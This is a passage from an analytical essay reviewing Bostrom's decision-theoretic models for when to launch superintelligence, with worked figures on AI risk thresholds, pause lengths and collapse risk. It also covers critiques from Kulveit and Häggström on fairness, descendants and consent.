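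His first model has only two options, which are to build superintelligence now or never. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance that it goes badly, building it raises life expectancy if

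(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% is a break-even point only for average life expectancy. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die, so the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, even though humanity would survive in the second case. The model also leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer.

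### How long to wait

The later models let AI risk fall over time. Let d be the yearly chance of dying without AI, a the yearly chance of dying after AI goes well, r the AI risk and k its yearly proportional fall. Waiting a year brings a chance d of dying before AI arrives, which forfeits the long life in the 1 − r of cases where AI would have gone well. In return, AI risk falls by kr, and the person gets one more ordinary year, worth a fraction a of the long life. At the best moment to launch, the two sides balance:

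d(1 − r) = kr + a

so

r = (d − a) / (d + k)

Bostrom sets d at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and a at 0.07%. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%. Starting from Alexander's 20%, AI risk would fall to that level in about eight months.

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. He first discounts future years by 3% a year, then assumes that life after AI is twice as good, and finally uses concave utility, which means that each extra year adds less value than the one before. Few people would stake their life on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and concave utility reflects that reluctance. With the value he uses, and without discounting, a life 35 times as long would be about 14 times as valuable. The table gives the best waits when AI risk falls by 10% a year:

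| Version of the model | AI risk now 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life after AI twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And concave utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of distant centuries, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. If life after AI would be better, the wait is shorter, because each year of delay postpones something more valuable.

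As in the long-term calculation, the best wait is longest when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. If AI risk starts at 50% and all years count equally, the best wait is zero when the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years when it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years when it falls by 90%.

In the final version, the risk from AI is still 18% to 21% at the best launch date for all three starting points in the table, far above the 0.69% in the long-term calculation.

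### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

Like AI Futures Project, Bostrom expects safety research to achieve the most late, once AI capable of becoming superintelligent exists. In his scenarios, AI risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point and 25% a year for the next year, so it drops by almost half in those 16 months. The rate then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

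Suppose this kind of AI is five years away and AI risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk would be 20% today, the best pause once the AI exists is about nine months. At 50%, it is 16 months. If people could also choose how fast to reach that point, the best plan in both cases, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to get there immediately and then pause for 16 months.

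The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, since speeding up is worthwhile only if safety research is much more productive once advanced AI arrives than before. Bostrom chose the rates of progress as illustrations. A 16-month pause would need rivals to cooperate, since a leader pausing alone could gain only about a year.

Bostrom also models a pause with no fixed length. Researchers test the system as they make it safer, and developers launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Across the eight scenarios, testing shortens or lengthens the average wait by up to two years, and it improves the expected outcome in every one.

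Barnett's worry that a pause could become indefinite matters more on this view than on the long-term one. If a two-year pause turned into 30 years, a large share of the people now alive would die before it ended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) suggests that a pause could also drag on because it would stop the huge flow of investment that recent progress has depended on, and that flow might be hard to restart. This is a conjecture about investors.

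### Adding collapse to the model

Bostrom mentions dangers to civilization but gives no separate rate for them. Steinhardt's catalogue provides a rough one. According to the line he fitted, disasters that each kill between a fraction A and a fraction B of people can be expected to kill 0.0002 × ln(B/A) of humanity per year. For disasters that kill between 1% and 100% of people, that is about 0.09% a year. Half of this comes from disasters that kill more than 10%, where the line is least reliable. Even the full 0.09% is only about an eighth of the ordinary death rate of 0.75% a year.

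The survivors of a global collapse would also lose most of the years they might have had, about 97% in Bostrom's model, because they would probably die of old age before anyone built advanced AI. For people now alive, L is therefore close to 1 even if civilization is certain to recover. If every disaster that killed at least 10% of humanity also caused a global collapse, everyone would face a 0.2% chance each year of losing the long life. Deaths in smaller disasters would bring the total to about 0.25%.

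The size of the effect depends on the ordinary death rate, and Bostrom's 2.5% is too high for the near future. It gives the right average lifespan, but it also implies that 22% of people now alive will die within ten years. At the current rate of 0.75%, about 7% would. Most people are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths are decades away. In the table, AI risk falls by 10% a year, all years count equally, and a successful AI removes the danger of collapse:

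| Yearly risk from catastrophe and collapse | Best wait from 20% AI risk, with Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | From 50% | Best wait from 20% AI risk, with a 0.75% death rate | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.4 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% (Steinhardt's deaths) | 4 months | 9.1 years | 10.2 years | 19 years |
| 0.25% (every large disaster causes collapse) | None | 8.6 years | 8.6 years | 17 years |
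| 0.69% (Alexander's 50% a century) | None | 7.5 years | 5.3 years | 14 years |

Steinhardt's figure shortens the best wait by a few months to a little over a year. Alexander's full rate shortens it by up to six years, but the best wait is still at least five years in three of the four columns. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with the current one has a larger effect than either. If AI risk starts at 20% and there is no risk of collapse, it lengthens the best wait by more than ten years.

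The waits in the last two columns are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the rate had risen to 1% by the time of launch, the best wait starting from 20% AI risk without any collapse would be 8.6 years rather than 11.4. The correction to the death rate matters less if people discount the future and expect a better life after AI, because even someone in no danger of dying would then have reason to avoid delay. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after AI, the correction changes the best wait from zero to 2.4 years at 20% AI risk, and from 6.7 to 11 years at 50%.

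Collapse matters even less for the short pause that Bostrom recommends. He tested doubling the death rate once the AI exists, which adds 2.5 percentage points a year, 25 times Steinhardt's figure. In the five-year scenario, this shortens the best pause from nine months to less than four if AI risk would be 20% today, but leaves it at 16 months if the risk would be 50%.

### Whether AI would extend life so much

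No treatment has yet stopped human ageing, so the 1,400 years are an assumption about what superintelligence could do. Bostrom considers the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. When he instead assumes a gain of only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk in the first model drops from 97% to 33%. In the model with steady safety progress, the best wait when AI risk starts at 20% rises from eight months to about 11 years.

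Slower ageing without superintelligence would also favour waiting. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, launching in 50 years might make sense, since most people could expect to live that long. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability, so his main results effectively leave it out.

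### Who gains and who loses

Old and young people have sharply conflicting interests in the launch date, so no single date is best for everyone. Someone with a 6% chance of dying each year, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, should accept an AI risk of up to about 36% rather than wait, if that risk falls by 10% a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate assumed in the model for people after AI. Starting from a 20% AI risk, that person would do best to wait more than 20 years, until their death rate begins to rise in middle age.

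Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of fairness do, therefore shortens the best wait before launch. The same weighting could lengthen the wait if years beyond about 70 added little value to a life, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that premise, arguing that old age seems less valuable mainly because it so often brings illness and loneliness.

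Bostrom also assumes in his models that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived their usual 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk in the first model would still be 77%. At that risk, nine people in ten would face a 77% chance of death with no prospect of a longer life. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but he doesn't address the question in the paper.

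### Descendants, humanity's survival and consent

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but replied that while concern for children favours a later launch, concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thought the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had planned but set aside and might never write.

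That omission can change the answer. Suppose someone values humanity's long-term survival as much as their own chance of living 1,400 years. With Bostrom's death rate, a background risk of 0.069%, and AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, their best wait is almost seven years rather than eight months. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much, their best wait is about 23 years.

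Nobody knows what weight most people would choose. One commenter pointed out that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they spend far more on their current citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for acceleration while keeping a "deniability clause". If critics call the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he is right that the models don't capture such preferences. He complains that an immediate launch is sometimes best even at a 95% risk,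 but in the model where all years count equally, that happens when safety research achieves nothing. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait more than 15 years.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing. In the online discussion, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view, though it might be one part of a more plausible one. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague case for acceleration, and Bostrom called that plausible.

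Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence. Bostrom has not answered him directly, but he told Kulveit that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice regardless of who ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give any developer the right to act on the result. Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation that would raise their life expectancy.
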